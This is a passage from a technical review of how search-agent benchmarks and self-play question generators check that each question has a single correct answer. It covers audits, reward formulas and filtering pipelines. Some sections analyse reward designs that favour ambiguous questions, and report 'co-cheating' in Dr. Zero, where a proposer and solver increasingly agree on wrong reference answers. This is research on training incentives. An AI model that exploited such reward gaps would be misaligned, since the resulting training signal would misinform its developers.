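That player is Park Jin-seong, known as Teddy, and the reference answer is Jin Air Green Wings. That team passed every check, but so did two others in his team history: Ever8 Winners, where he played from May to November 2016, and a team recorded as "Seoul", where he spent a brief period in August 2015.

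Someone who starts from Jin Air only has to confirm that Teddy used to play there. But a player can have several previous teams. Jin Air was the most recent of the three, so it is the only correct answer only if "previously" means "immediately before the transfer". The question could have specified this by adding "immediately". The researchers instead changed the reference so that any of the three teams counts as correct.

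This alternative was easy to find because the same team history supports all three answers. The other two questions with clearly different answers are similar. In one, Barbara Hodgson wrote both books, and a library's description of her collection covers the conditions for each. In the other, Rojowski and Muszyńska both study mushrooms, and their papers overlap.

None of the second answers in the six cases comes from an unrelated part of the web. That could be chance with so few cases, but it is also what one would expect from a collection built around the reference answers. Such a collection includes any second answer that shares documents with the reference answer, but often leaves out those that appear only in other documents.

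### What the audit can miss

The verifier doesn't suggest answers of its own, so the audit can find Ever8 Winners only if at least one of the agent's attempts ends in that answer.

An agent that already associates a question with its reference answer from memory may go straight to that answer and never encounter another. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, tested on BrowseComp questions without search, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. It also traced the agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus and found that, for every model analysed, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the search results.

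A proposed answer must also have evidence in the collection. Suppose the agent remembers a second television series and suggests it, but the collection has nothing about one actor's father. The verifier marks that check "not found", the series scores below 1, and the audit doesn't flag the question as having two answers. The researchers could search the web when they reviewed flagged questions, but they wouldn't have reviewed this one.

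The verifier can also overlook evidence. In a sample of checks on correct answers, the researchers found that GPT-5-mini had marked 3 of 58 "not found" even though the evidence supported them. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, a correct answer would pass 13 checks in a row only about half the time. Proposing the answer again wouldn't help, because FineVerify normally reuses its first result for each answer. The estimate is rough because the sample included only five correct answers, but requiring a perfect score makes the audit more likely to miss valid alternatives.

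The audit's 3% is best read as a minimum, because its reviewers could rule out false alarms but could not find alternatives that the system never flagged.

### Rival answers from the live web

LiveBrowseComp checks more directly for rival answers. Human writers wrote its 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5) attempt each question eight times with search tools. Human verifiers then search the web for every answer the models propose, and remove the question if any answer other than the reference meets all its conditions. Three people do this independently, and a fourth resolves disagreements.

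In a sample task, the question describes an art film about diaspora made by two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method. The reference answer is *Where do I go from Here?* The human verifier also receives the titles *The Diaspora Project*, *Zero Based* and *Homecoming*, and has to check each against every condition. Unlike FineVerify's verifier, this person isn't limited to previously collected documents.

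| Benchmark or audit | Source of rival answers | Where checkers looked for evidence | Ambiguous questions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | None requested | Mostly pages found for the reference answer | 13 of about 1,005 |
| FineVerify | Repeated attempts by an agent | Fixed collection, then the web for flagged questions | 6 of 200 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Several AI systems | Live web | 115 of 404 |
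| LiveBrowseComp | Four models, eight attempts each | Live web | Not reported |

The rates in the last column differ partly because the questions differ, and BrowseComp-Plus had also removed some ambiguous questions before FineVerify sampled it. But the highest rate by far comes from a check that collected rival answers from several systems and had people test them outside a fixed collection, while the lowest comes from a check in which nobody was asked to look for rival answers.

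Even 32 attempts may miss a second answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of ending in that answer, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 32 will. If the chance per attempt is 5%, this falls to 81%, and at 2% it falls to 48%. Low rates are plausible because the same four models often missed even the reference answer, giving it in only 28% to 38% of their attempts at the finished questions.

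Like the agents in the A²Search audit, the four models may miss the same valid answers if they all used the same search service, as they did in LiveBrowseComp's evaluations. LiveBrowseComp acknowledges that "absolute uniqueness cannot be guaranteed". It also accepts that the procedure may discard some good questions, which is reasonable because missing a valid alternative answer would lead to correct responses being marked wrong.

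### What a fixed collection is worth

A fixed collection lets researchers change one part of a system and measure the effect. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a word-matching retriever and 70.1% with a dense one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the live web, a similar gain could also come from new pages or a change in the search engine. LiveBrowseComp keeps archived snapshots of its benchmark but tests agents on the live web, so someone who repeats the test next year may get different results.

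In one experiment with BrowseComp-Plus, researchers removed every document that supported a reference answer and let six models search what was left, which would have been nearly impossible on the web. On average, the models gave the reference answer to 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they answered without searching.

The main evidence for the reference answer was removed to study how much agents rely on memory, and any answer other than the reference counted as wrong. The same setup could also help find second valid answers. Without that evidence, agents would be more likely to settle on a different answer, which people could then check on the live web. Most of these answers would be wrong, since the remaining documents are mainly distractors, but a valid one would show that the question is ambiguous.

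The effect of hidden alternative answers on scores depends on how common they are. The larger model in *Bathys* scored 80.5% on the original BrowseComp, so 19.5% of its answers were marked wrong. If 3% of the questions had a second answer and the model gave it half the time, this would lower its score by 1.5 points, a small part of that 19.5%. If the share were 28%, as in BrowseComp-ZH before its cleanup, the score would be 14 points lower, and most of the model's apparent failures would be correct answers. The true share is probably much closer to 3%, because BrowseComp questions have so many conditions, but the audits so far can't show how close.

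Despite this drawback, the fixed collection is worth using to compare retrievers or agents under the same conditions, especially when the differences are as large as GPT-5's 14 points. A gap of one or two points is less convincing, because one agent may be more likely to choose the reference answer when it finds two possible answers. The collection is much weaker evidence that the questions have only one answer.

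A fixed collection doesn't have to be one-sided. Its developers could have several agents search the live web for rival answers, have people check them, and add the evidence for every valid rival before freezing the documents. They could then reword the ambiguous questions or accept more than one answer, as FineVerify did and as DeepSearchQA does by design. The main obstacle is the labour of checking the answers. With LiveBrowseComp's 32 attempts per question, the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus would produce up to 26,560 answers. Many would be duplicates, and some question-generation systems already automate part of the checking, but people would still have to examine the close cases.

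## Dr. Zero: agreement between question writer and solver

People can check every question in a benchmark for rival answers with enough labour, but a self-play system writes thousands of new questions in each round of training, so it needs an automatic check. *Dr. Zero*, which researchers at Meta and the University of Illinois released in January 2026, uses its solver for this. The proposer reads a source document and writes a question with a reference answer. The solver then tries the question five times, and the proposer is rewarded if some attempts match the reference answer and some don't. Mixed results suggest that a solver can find the answer but that the question isn't trivial.

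Dr. Zero has no separate RAG check, but the prompt calls for a "single, unambiguous answer" and requires the source document or search results to support every step. The developers acknowledge that these rules and the reward together "reduce, but do not eliminate" incorrect and ambiguous answers.

### What an ambiguous question earns

If k of the five attempts match, the proposer's reward is

r = (5 − k)/4 for k = 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 0 for k = 0 or 5.

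The reward is therefore 1 for one match and 0.25 for four matches. A separate reward of up to 0.5 for correct formatting doesn't depend on whether the question is ambiguous.

Suppose each attempt misses with probability q, independently of the others. The expected reward is then

(5/4)(q − q⁵).

The first term is the average of (5 − k)/4 over all possible results. The second term removes the case where all five attempts miss, which earns nothing.

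| Question | Chance of a match per attempt | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, easy | 90% | 0.125 |
| One answer, hard | 20% | 0.59 |
| Two equally likely answers | 50% | 0.59 |
| Three equally likely answers | 33% | 0.67 |
| Five equally likely answers | 20% | 0.59 |
| Ten equally likely answers | 10% | 0.39 |

A question with five equally likely answers earns nearly five times as much reward as a clear question that the solver gets right 90% of the time. As in Search Self-play, the ambiguous question earns the same reward as an equally hard question with one answer.

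Unlike that system, Dr. Zero discourages extreme vagueness. But its expected reward peaks at a success rate of about 33%, so a question with three equally likely answers gets almost the maximum. The developers also tried a reward that peaks at 50%, and the resulting agent scored slightly lower on average after one round (29.5 against 30.4). Among ambiguous questions, that change would only shift the highest reward from those with three equally likely answers to those with two.

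Training also groups questions by the number of hops the prompt asked for, and favours those that earn more than their group's average. By default, 40% of questions have one hop, and a trained solver should find most of those easy. Suppose nine in ten one-hop questions are clear and earn 0.125, while the tenth has five equally likely answers and earns 0.59. The group's average is about 0.17, so the update favours the ambiguous question and slightly discourages the other nine.

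### Questions written from one passage

The proposer is supposed to search for facts beyond its source document. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the system with two models and found that the proposer rarely did this. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 20,201 questions meant to need two or more hops, but used search for only one of them. For 96% of these questions, the answer was already in the source passage. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, skipped the search for 85% of its multi-hop questions, and 84% had their answer in the passage.

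Many of these questions are probably still unambiguous. One asks which beach an Australian battalion first landed on during the invasion of Lae, and the answer in the passage is Red Beach. But a single passage is even less likely to mention a second answer than the three documents in the Temptations case.

Another question, supposedly with three hops, was "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?" The reference answer was "Abelian", which the passage supports by stating that this group is abelian. But a mathematician would reject the question, because the group depends on G and "abelian" describes infinitely many groups without identifying one.

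### Agreement on wrong answers

A reference answer can also be wrong. The *Dr. Zero* paper prints a run in which the source document is about Steven Febey, who played Australian rules football for Melbourne. The proposer was looking for another Melbourne player who had appeared in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals. Its first search was inconclusive, so the proposer suggested Robert Harvey "based on historical knowledge", though Harvey spent his career at a different club, St Kilda. It then searched for his name together with Melbourne's and treated the results as confirmation.

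At first, such a mistake should earn the proposer little reward. If the solver never answers "Robert Harvey", nothing matches and the difficulty reward is 0. But a solver that trains on the pair may learn to give the wrong answer. Once it does so in 20% of its attempts at a similar question, that question has an expected reward of 0.59, so training can reinforce the proposer's error.

In *False Frontiers*, Chen and colleagues tested whether this happens. They reran Dr. Zero for three rounds with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. At every training step, they saved the source document, the reference answer and the five solver replies that determined the proposer's reward. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out its own answer from the source document and judged the reference answer and the replies against that answer. Its verdicts never influenced training, and it left about 14% of the cases unresolved.

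In the first round, the reference answer and the solver's reply matched but were both wrong in 0.4% of judged pairs for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger one. By the third round, the rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", though they don't mean the proposer and solver coordinate intentionally.

Their published averages make it possible to work out what happened in the rest of the pairs in the third round:

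| Auditor's verdict | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| Reference answer right, solver wrong | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Reference answer wrong, solver right | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The training software can check only whether two answers match. It recorded 71.0% agreement for the smaller model, and about one in 12 of those matches was a shared mistake. For the larger model, agreement was 75.2%, and about one match in nine was a shared mistake. About a quarter of the reference answers were wrong.

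Harder questions could explain a fall in accuracy, but they wouldn't make the proposer and solver agree on a wrong answer more often. One model made all the judgments, so the exact percentages depend on its reliability, but a constant error rate would not produce a rise from under 1% to 6% or more.

### Two ways to reduce shared mistakes

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, multi-sample verification, checks a question before it enters training. The model being trained answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it, and it never sees the proposer's answer. If at least two answers in each group agree and the two majority answers match, the majority answer becomes the reference answer. Otherwise, the software rejects the question.

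The second remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver determines the proposer's reward. It splits the source documents into two halves and trains an extra solver on the questions from each half. Each extra solver attempts only questions from the other half, so it has never trained on a reference answer from the document behind the question. The main solver still trains on questions from both halves.

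| Method | Shared mistakes, 4B | Shared mistakes, 9B | Benchmark average, 4B | Benchmark average, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Multi-sample verification | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1 | 51.5 |

The benchmark averages come from only 1,325 questions, so multi-sample verification's gains of less than one point could easily be due to chance. CrossFit's gains of more than eight points are much too large for that. Multi-sample verification also increases compute by about 90%, compared with 72% to 79% for CrossFit.

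To find out why CrossFit works, Chen and colleagues gave different solvers the same 3,000 saved questions and reference answers. With the usual solver, shared mistakes made up 5.8% of the pairs for the 4B model and 7.3% for the 9B model. The rates were no lower with a second solver trained on the same documents, at 6.4% and 8.7%. Splitting the questions at random lowered the rates slightly, but questions from one document could still end up in both halves. When the split kept each document's questions together, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the shared mistakes came from training on the same sources.

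CrossFit may not help with ambiguity, though. Suppose the system writes several questions about Temptations singers from Otis Williams's page. The usual solver might learn to answer "Otis Williams" 80% of the time, and the expected reward for such a question would fall to 0.25. A solver that had never trained on that page might still name him only 20% of the time, so the expected reward would stay at 0.59. CrossFit removes the effect of training on the same page, so it could keep the reward for an ambiguous question high for longer.

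### "Temptations singer" and the six answers

Multi-sample verification looks more promising for ambiguous questions. If Dr. Zero's proposer wrote "Temptations singer" from Otis Williams's page, a model given that page would almost certainly answer "Otis Williams" three times. Without the page, the model would have to search, and in Search Self-play, searching for this question led one attempt to David Ruffin and another to Williams.

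The question passes only if at least two of the three answers without the page name Williams. If each does so with probability p, the chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³.

With five equally likely singers, p is 0.2 and the question passes 10.4% of the time. Requiring all three to name Williams would cut this to 0.8%. A plain RAG check with the same page would almost always pass the question.

The result changes if the model gives one answer more often than the other. If it names Williams 80% of the time, the question passes 90% of the time, even though Ruffin is still just as correct. Popularity bias in the retriever or in the model's memory can cause this imbalance.

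In the earlier example, 70% of the questions have one answer. Suppose the model gets each of those right 90% of the time without the source, so that they pass 97% of the time. If every ambiguous question has five equally likely answers, the share of accepted questions with one answer rises from 70% to about 96%. If the model instead favours one answer to each ambiguous question, giving it 80% of the time, and that answer is the reference answer, the share rises only to about 72%.

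The check also discards good questions. If a hard question has only one answer and the model gets it right 20% of the time without the source, it passes as rarely as "Temptations singer". Dr. Zero's reward was designed to find such hard questions. Six answers from one model don't show whether a question has several correct answers or one correct answer that the model often missed, so someone has to check the answers that disagree.

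### Would the audit notice a second correct answer?

Like a check that uses only the source document, the audit can miss other correct answers. For "Temptations singer", GPT-6 Astra would work from Otis Williams's page, arrive at "Otis Williams" and mark the reference answer right. It would also mark a solver's answer of "Otis Williams" right, so the pair would count as genuine agreement. It would probably mark "David Ruffin" wrong if that page didn't mention him.

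The published figures include almost no replies that were counted as right but differed from a right reference answer, even though GPT-6 Astra may well know that Ruffin sang with the group. In the third round, the audit counted 66.9% of the smaller model's replies as right, made up of 64.9% that matched a right reference answer and 2.0% that corrected a wrong one. The larger model's 68.9% is likewise made up of 66.4% and 2.5%. Rounding could hide a different right answer in at most about 0.2% of the pairs.

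If 5% of the questions had five equally likely answers and the audit recognised all of them, about 4% of the pairs would contain two different right answers. Either such questions were extremely rare, or the audit counted the other answers as wrong. The second explanation is more likely, because the auditor took its own answer from the document used to write the question.

The 6.1% and 8.8% are therefore rates of agreement on answers that the auditor judged wrong. They are a poor measure of how many questions were ambiguous, and are neither a minimum nor a maximum for that number. An ambiguous question can add nothing to these rates, as in the Temptations case, or it can inflate them. Suppose a question asks for a singer's record label, and the singer recorded for both Warner Bros. and Columbia, according to the passage. If the proposer and solver both answer "Columbia" but the auditor settles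 on "Warner Bros.", a valid agreement may count as a shared mistake. Some ambiguous questions may also be among the 14% of cases that the auditor left unresolved.

The audit could be extended to look for ambiguity, because the saved data already include the solver's competing replies. A judge could search the whole index for evidence supporting each reply that didn't match the reference answer, much as the A²Search audit did. The judge could start with the pairs where the auditor considered the reference answer right and the reply wrong (9.8% and 7.3% of the total). Most of those replies are probably real mistakes, but any valid alternatives that the auditor rejected are likely to be among them.

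### Evidence tests in EVE-Agent and Dr. Free

Two other systems try to ensure that the evidence behind a question matters. Arai and Ichikawa (2026) argue in *EVE-Agent* that every generated question should come with an answer and a passage of source text that can be shown to contribute. According to Qian and colleagues, the system still rewards difficulty but also rewards useful evidence. This should discourage answers with no support, such as Robert Harvey. It wouldn't necessarily discourage "Temptations singer", because useful evidence suggests that a question can be answered, but not that it has only one answer. A sentence about Otis Williams's career is very useful to a model trying to produce his name, even if other singers also fit the question.

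Dr. Free, the system that Qian and colleagues propose, drops the reward for difficulty altogether. It starts with a chain of facts from Wikidata5M, a large database of facts linked to Wikipedia articles, and gives the proposer a passage for each item in the chain. A frozen copy of the model then measures how likely the reference answer is with different sets of passages. For a multi-hop question, the gain is

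g = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(shortcut),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The shortcuts are no passages at all, the source passage alone, the results of one search for the question, and each passage in the chain alone. The reward grows with g, up to a limit, and is zero if any shortcut works as well as the full chain.

This would stop "Temptations singer" from earning the evidence reward as a multi-hop question, since Otis Williams's page is enough by itself. But a real multi-hop question can be ambiguous and still earn a high reward. For example, the question "What is the record label of the performer of 'What Kind of Love'?" has the reference answer Columbia. If the passages in the chain mention Columbia and not Warner Bros., together they may make "Columbia" very likely, even if none of them does so alone.

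A search that finds the other label can even help such a question. If the results mention Warner Bros., "Columbia" becomes less likely given those results, so the search is a weaker shortcut and g stays the same or rises. The effect is reversed for single-hop questions, where the reward measures how much the search results raise the likelihood of the reference answer compared with no documents. Results that also name a rival answer should lower that reward, which gives the proposer some incentive to avoid ambiguity that shows up in the search results.

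Dr. Free relies mainly on other safeguards for uniqueness. It excludes names that could refer to more than one database entry, which should remove many questions like those about George Smith. It also keeps only about 40 relation types, which are supposed to lead to one target or nearly one. But these include record label, employer, occupation, award received and "educated at", which often have several values for one person.

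The prompt also requires the proposer to justify why each step is unique and to stop if one isn't. The template for this justification reads "unique? yes, because ...", so the "yes" is already filled in. The proposer has no search tool at this stage and must treat the supplied passages as complete, so it can't easily discover a label they leave out.

Qian and colleagues do use a uniqueness judgment when they audit the finished questions, but they use it to detect shortcuts. GPT-4o receives a question and one of the shortcut contexts, and decides whether that context supports a single answer. If it does, and the answer matches the reference, the question counts as having a shortcut. The source passage alone was enough for 81 of 100 Dr. Zero questions, compared with three of 100 from Dr. Free. Dr. Free's questions therefore depend much more on combining evidence. Its agents scored higher on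 average than Dr. Zero's with all five models tested.

The same audit gave GPT-4o the top three search results for each question. The results supported a single answer that matched the reference for only 65 of the Dr. Zero questions. At least 16 questions therefore appeared to have one answer in the source passage but failed the search test. Some of those searches probably missed the evidence, while others may have returned a second valid answer. The published totals combine these cases, although only a second valid answer would show that a question was ambiguous.

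## Uniqueness checks in question-generation pipelines

Many developers write their training questions before training begins, using a pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs and models that drafts, rewrites and filters questions. A pipeline can spend more time on each question than self-play can, so it can run live web searches and have strong agents attempt the question repeatedly. But most pipelines also make questions harder by replacing names with vague descriptions, which is a major source of ambiguity.

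### How vague descriptions let in more answers

A question that contains a distinctive name is often too easy, because a model may remember the answer or find it with one search for the name. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to rewrite the details in its medical questions. Dates become periods, places become descriptions of their function, and people become occupations or relationships. Medical terms become symptoms, and exact numbers become ranges or comparisons.

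Each of these changes replaces a detail that fits one thing with a description that may fit several. *REDSearcher* also writes clues that require other tools, such as a city "about two hours' drive west" of a named place, or a scholar with roughly a given number of citations. Several cities may fit the first clue. Citation counts change, so the second could fit a different scholar next year.

An example question in *Bathys* shows how little it takes to let in a second answer. It asks for the release year of a film with three actors, whom it describes by their roles: Ivan Locke in *Locke* (Tom Hardy), Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* (Gary Oldman), and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job* (Michael Caine). Going by the credited casts, these films fit:

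| Actors identified | Films that fit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Oldman | *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012), *Lawless* (2012), *Child 44* (2015) | 4 |
| Hardy and Caine | *Inception* (2010), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) | 2 |
| Oldman and Caine | *Batman Begins* (2005), *The Dark Knight* (2008), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) | 3 |
| All three | *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) | 1 |

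Suppose a pipeline replaced the Churchill clue with "an actor who has won the Academy Award for Best Actor". Oldman fits, but so do Leonardo DiCaprio and Cillian Murphy, who are both in *Inception*. Two films now match instead of one, and 2010 is as correct an answer as 2012. *Dunkirk* (2017) is arguably a third match, since it features Hardy and Murphy, and Caine has an uncredited voice role.

This fragility is partly deliberate. Let Cᵢ be the set of films that fit clue i, t the intended film and f(C) the set of different release years in C. *Bathys* requires

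|f(Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ)| ≥ 2 for every pair of clues, and C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ = {t}.

The first condition prevents a solver from getting the answer with only two clues. But it also means that if rewriting makes any one of the three clues useless, at least two answers fit.

However, a vaguer clue doesn't always make a question ambiguous. Without "1969", the *Italian Job* clue would also fit Mark Wahlberg, who played Charlie Croker in the 2003 remake. He hasn't made a film with both Hardy and Oldman, so the question would still have one answer. A pipeline therefore has to test the clues together.

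Lin and colleagues have the rewriting model review its own work over at least five rounds, using a four-point checklist. One point is whether the new wording still leads to a single answer. The model also checks whether revealing details remain and whether the question is still too easy, and either check can lead it to make the wording even vaguer.

### Asking a model that has only the source text

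The simplest check is to ask a model whether the question has one answer. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) do this in *MTA-Agent* while building multi-hop questions about images. Their agent starts with an image question whose answer is a named person, place or thing. It finds web pages about that answer, and GPT-5.1 uses them to draft a follow-up question, a new answer and a supporting excerpt. An initial check compares the facts with the excerpt and judges whether the answer is unique.

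The excerpt is poor evidence that an answer is unique, because it may mention only one of a singer's several record labels. *SearchArt* has a similar limitation. When it lengthens a question, it keeps the longer version only if the answer is "uniquely determined by the supporting evidence", but that evidence may also omit other correct answers.

In Peng and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 then searches the live web and judges again whether the follow-up question has a single answer. It may find the other labels this way, but the result still depends on what it searches for.

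GPT-5 also checks that removing the name from the question would leave it without a definite answer. This is a useful test of whether the name matters, but an ambiguous question can pass it. For example, "What is Rodney Crowell's record label?" can't be answered without the name, but it has several answers even with it.

Checking each step separately is sensible, because if every step has one answer, the whole chain does too. But the combined question must keep the details that made each step's answer unique.

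### Checks that the answer can be found

Other pipelines test whether a search leads to the reference answer. *REDSearcher* applies five filters, starting with the cheapest:

1. Discard the question if a model answers it correctly without tools.
2. Search for the question, and discard it if the reference answer is missing from the snippets of the top 50 results.
3. Discard it if it contradicts the evidence used to write it.
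4. Have a strong agent attempt it several times, and keep it if at least one attempt gives the reference answer.
5. Discard it if the agent's results include a plausible alternative answer.

Only the last filter tests uniqueness. In the top-50 test, a search for the vague film question might well return both *The Dark Knight Rises* and *Inception*, but the software would look only for the reference answer.

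Peng and colleagues use search results in almost the opposite way, discarding a combined question if a search service can return its final answer directly, because that would let a solver skip the intermediate steps. Neither test establishes whether a question has only one answer.

In S³-R1, Goel and colleagues compare an answer from the source documents with one from 40 search results, which also tests mainly whether the evidence can be found. Their choice of starting questions may add to the ambiguity. They had a trained agent attempt each existing training question five times and selected the 10,000 questions with the lowest values of

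average score − variance of the scores,

where the score measures word overlap with the reference answer. Suppose the agent gives the reference answer half the time and an equally valid answer with no words in common the other half. The average is 0.5 and the variance about 0.25, so the question gets about 0.25, compared with 1 for a question the agent always answers correctly.

The questions came from MuSiQue, the most ambiguous of the three datasets in the main A²Search audit. Ambiguous questions could well be overrepresented among the 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote new questions from the same documents, using some of these hard questions as examples. The new questions may have the same faults.

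*SearchArt* also selects for difficulty. A baseline agent attempts each question N times with search tools, and the pipeline prioritizes questions the agent gets right in at most half of the attempts. A stronger agent then attempts each question N times, and the pipeline keeps the question if at least one answer matches the reference answer.

With N = 4, a clear question that each agent answers correctly 90% of the time meets both conditions only about 5% of the time, because it is too easy. A question with two equally likely answers, where each agent matches the reference half the time, meets both about 64% of the time. The conditions are good at removing easy questions and questions with unusable reference answers, but they favor this kind of ambiguity.

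### Why repeated agreement can mislead

A stricter rule is to keep a question only if repeated attempts give the same answer. *SearchArt* applies this rule to its set of everyday user questions. Lin and colleagues require several models to agree on the answers to the initial questions before the rewriting described above.

Suppose a question has two correct answers and each of five runs gives the more favored one with probability p. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that all five agree is

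p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance of the favored answer in each run | All five runs agree | The other answer appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% |

Requiring five runs to agree works well when each run is equally likely to reach either of an ambiguous question's two answers, because it rejects about 94% of such questions. But a shared index can easily make one answer much more likely. If the retriever ranks a page about one answer near the top for almost every query, and the page about the other answer is missing or ranked far down, each run may reach the first answer 95% of the time. All five runs then agree about 77% of the time.

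Adding runs only slowly reduces the chance that an ambiguous question passes. With a 95% split, there is still a 36% chance that 20 runs all agree, and it takes 59 runs to bring this below 5%. The rule also often rejects difficult questions that have only one answer. If the agent finds that answer half the time and its wrong answers are all different, five runs agree only 3% of the time, so the question is far less likely to pass than the ambiguous one with the 95% split.

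The runs may also share more than the index. For training, *SearchArt* stores the results of each search and reuses them whenever an agent sends an identical query. This saves money and makes results repeatable, but a page missing from the stored results will be missing from every run that uses that query. The check in *False Frontiers* that compares answers with and without the source document has a similar weakness when the same singer is the most common answer in both groups.

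*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement differently, by asking models directly about uniqueness. Its pipeline builds questions from a citation network of scientific papers. For each question, the software picks four models at random from a pool of 20. Each model runs its own searches and judges whether the reference answer is correct and whether it is the only correct one. The pipeline keeps the question only if all four models answer yes to both.

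This pipeline rejects a question if any of its four models finds a second answer. If each model has an independent 30% chance of finding a second answer, at least one of the four finds it 76% of the time. But if all four miss the same page for the same reason, using four models is no better than using one.

The 20 models in the pool also come from only two companies, with six versions of Claude from Anthropic and 14 models from OpenAI. A random draw of four models will be all OpenAI models about 21% of the time. Models from the same company may have been trained on much of the same text, which would make them more likely to overlook the same obscure answer.

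### An attacker that looks for counterexamples

*Marco DeepResearch* tells a model to find a different answer. Its pipeline picks an answer from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and builds a profile of places, dates, numbers, categories and relationships. Three model roles then work on the question:

- The Generator chooses two or three facts from the profile and words them vaguely.
- The Attacker searches for something other than the intended answer that fits all of them.
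- If the Attacker succeeds, the Analyzer adds a condition to tell the two apart, and the Attacker tries again.

The loop ends when the Attacker finds nothing and the question has at least the required number of conditions, or after ten rounds.

In an invented example, the intended answer is *The Dark Knight Rises*. The Generator writes the question "Which film features the actor who played Ivan Locke, the actor who played Charlie Croker in 1969, and a winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor?" The Attacker identifies the first two as Tom Hardy and Michael Caine, compares their credits, and finds *Inception*, which also fits because Leonardo DiCaprio has won the award.

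The Analyzer now needs a fact that separates the two films. Christopher Nolan directed both, so naming the director wouldn't help. The Analyzer adds "released after 2010", which excludes *Inception*. The Attacker searches the cast lists again and finds no other film with both Hardy and Caine, so the loop ends with four conditions.

| Stage | Films with credited roles that fit | Including Caine's voice in *Dunkirk* |
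|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2 | 3 |
| After the repair | 1 | 2 |

*Dunkirk* came out in 2017, so the new condition doesn't exclude it. Requiring the film to last more than two and a half hours would have excluded both *Inception* and *Dunkirk*. But the Analyzer had no reason to prefer that condition, because the Attacker had found only *Inception*.

*Marco DeepResearch* argues that the loop converges because every round adds a condition and every condition removes some of the counterexamples. It is true that adding conditions can never let in new answers. If Aₖ is the set of answers that fit after k rounds, then

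Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ.

Adding conditions for ten rounds doesn't guarantee that only one answer is left. If 40 other answers fit at the start and each new condition removes one, 30 remain. The loop can also stop early, since it ends when the Attacker fails to find another answer, even if one exists.

The pipeline turns the conditions into a natural-language question and hides names that would give the answer away only after the loop ends. If this step changed "released after 2010" to "released in the early twenty-first century", *Inception* would fit again. For questions that an agent writes while exploring the web, however, the pipeline checks for alternative answers after another agent has attempted the question, and sends questions with too few conditions back for revision.

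*Bathys*, whose method comes from an earlier system, Glasseek, runs its main check on the finished question. One agent estimates the difficulty by attempting the question repeatedly. Another tries to solve the question and searches for competing answers before it sees the reference answer and its evidence. That order should reduce the tendency, seen in the number-rule experiments, to look mainly for evidence that fits a guess.

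The pipeline then tests the combined clues again, using only the information visible in the question. The question fails if the agent can't rule out a competing candidate, so an agent that found *Dunkirk* would have to determine whether a voice role counts. If the agent finds another valid answer, the pipeline can restore a missing detail, such as the title *Darkest Hour*. It then repeats all the checks, because the added detail may make the question too easy. It discards questions that still fail after a fixed number of repairs.

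*Bathys* also stores the candidates it checked and the history of repairs, so someone auditing the result can see that the agent considered *Inception* but not *Dunkirk*.

### What the developers have measured

Most of the published measures describe the general quality of the questions or their value for training:

| Source | Measure | Result | What it shows about uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Human review of 444 multi-hop examples | 97.7% clear; 89.4% of single-step answers correct; 76.3% need the image | Nothing directly |
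| *REDSearcher* | Human check of 500 questions | Over 85% consistent and sufficiently supported | Nothing directly |
| *REDSearcher* | Human evaluation of a later agent check | Error rate cut to 10% of its original level | Counts multiple answers among other errors |
| *Marco DeepResearch* | Human review of 100 questions | Under 10% have a clear mismatch between question and answer | Nothing directly |
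| *Marco DeepResearch* | Training with and without the attack loop | Scores change by −0.4 to +2.3 points | Indirect evidence |
| Goel and colleagues | Training with and without the new questions | Scores rise by 1.2 to 8.4 points with eight attempts | Nothing directly |

The human check of 500 *REDSearcher* questions suggests that most were well formed, but the checkers weren't looking for alternative answers. With 30 minutes to search, people solved 47% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 40% right. These low rates could reflect difficulty, ambiguity or both.

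The later agent check in *REDSearcher* comes closer to measuring uniqueness. Its developers noticed that automatically written questions often had several valid answers or inconsistent reference answers, so they added an agent that searches for evidence and judges whether each question used in reinforcement learning is valid. The check cut errors to a tenth, which is a large improvement but could mean a fall from 20% to 2% or from 5% to 0.5%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing ambiguous questions.

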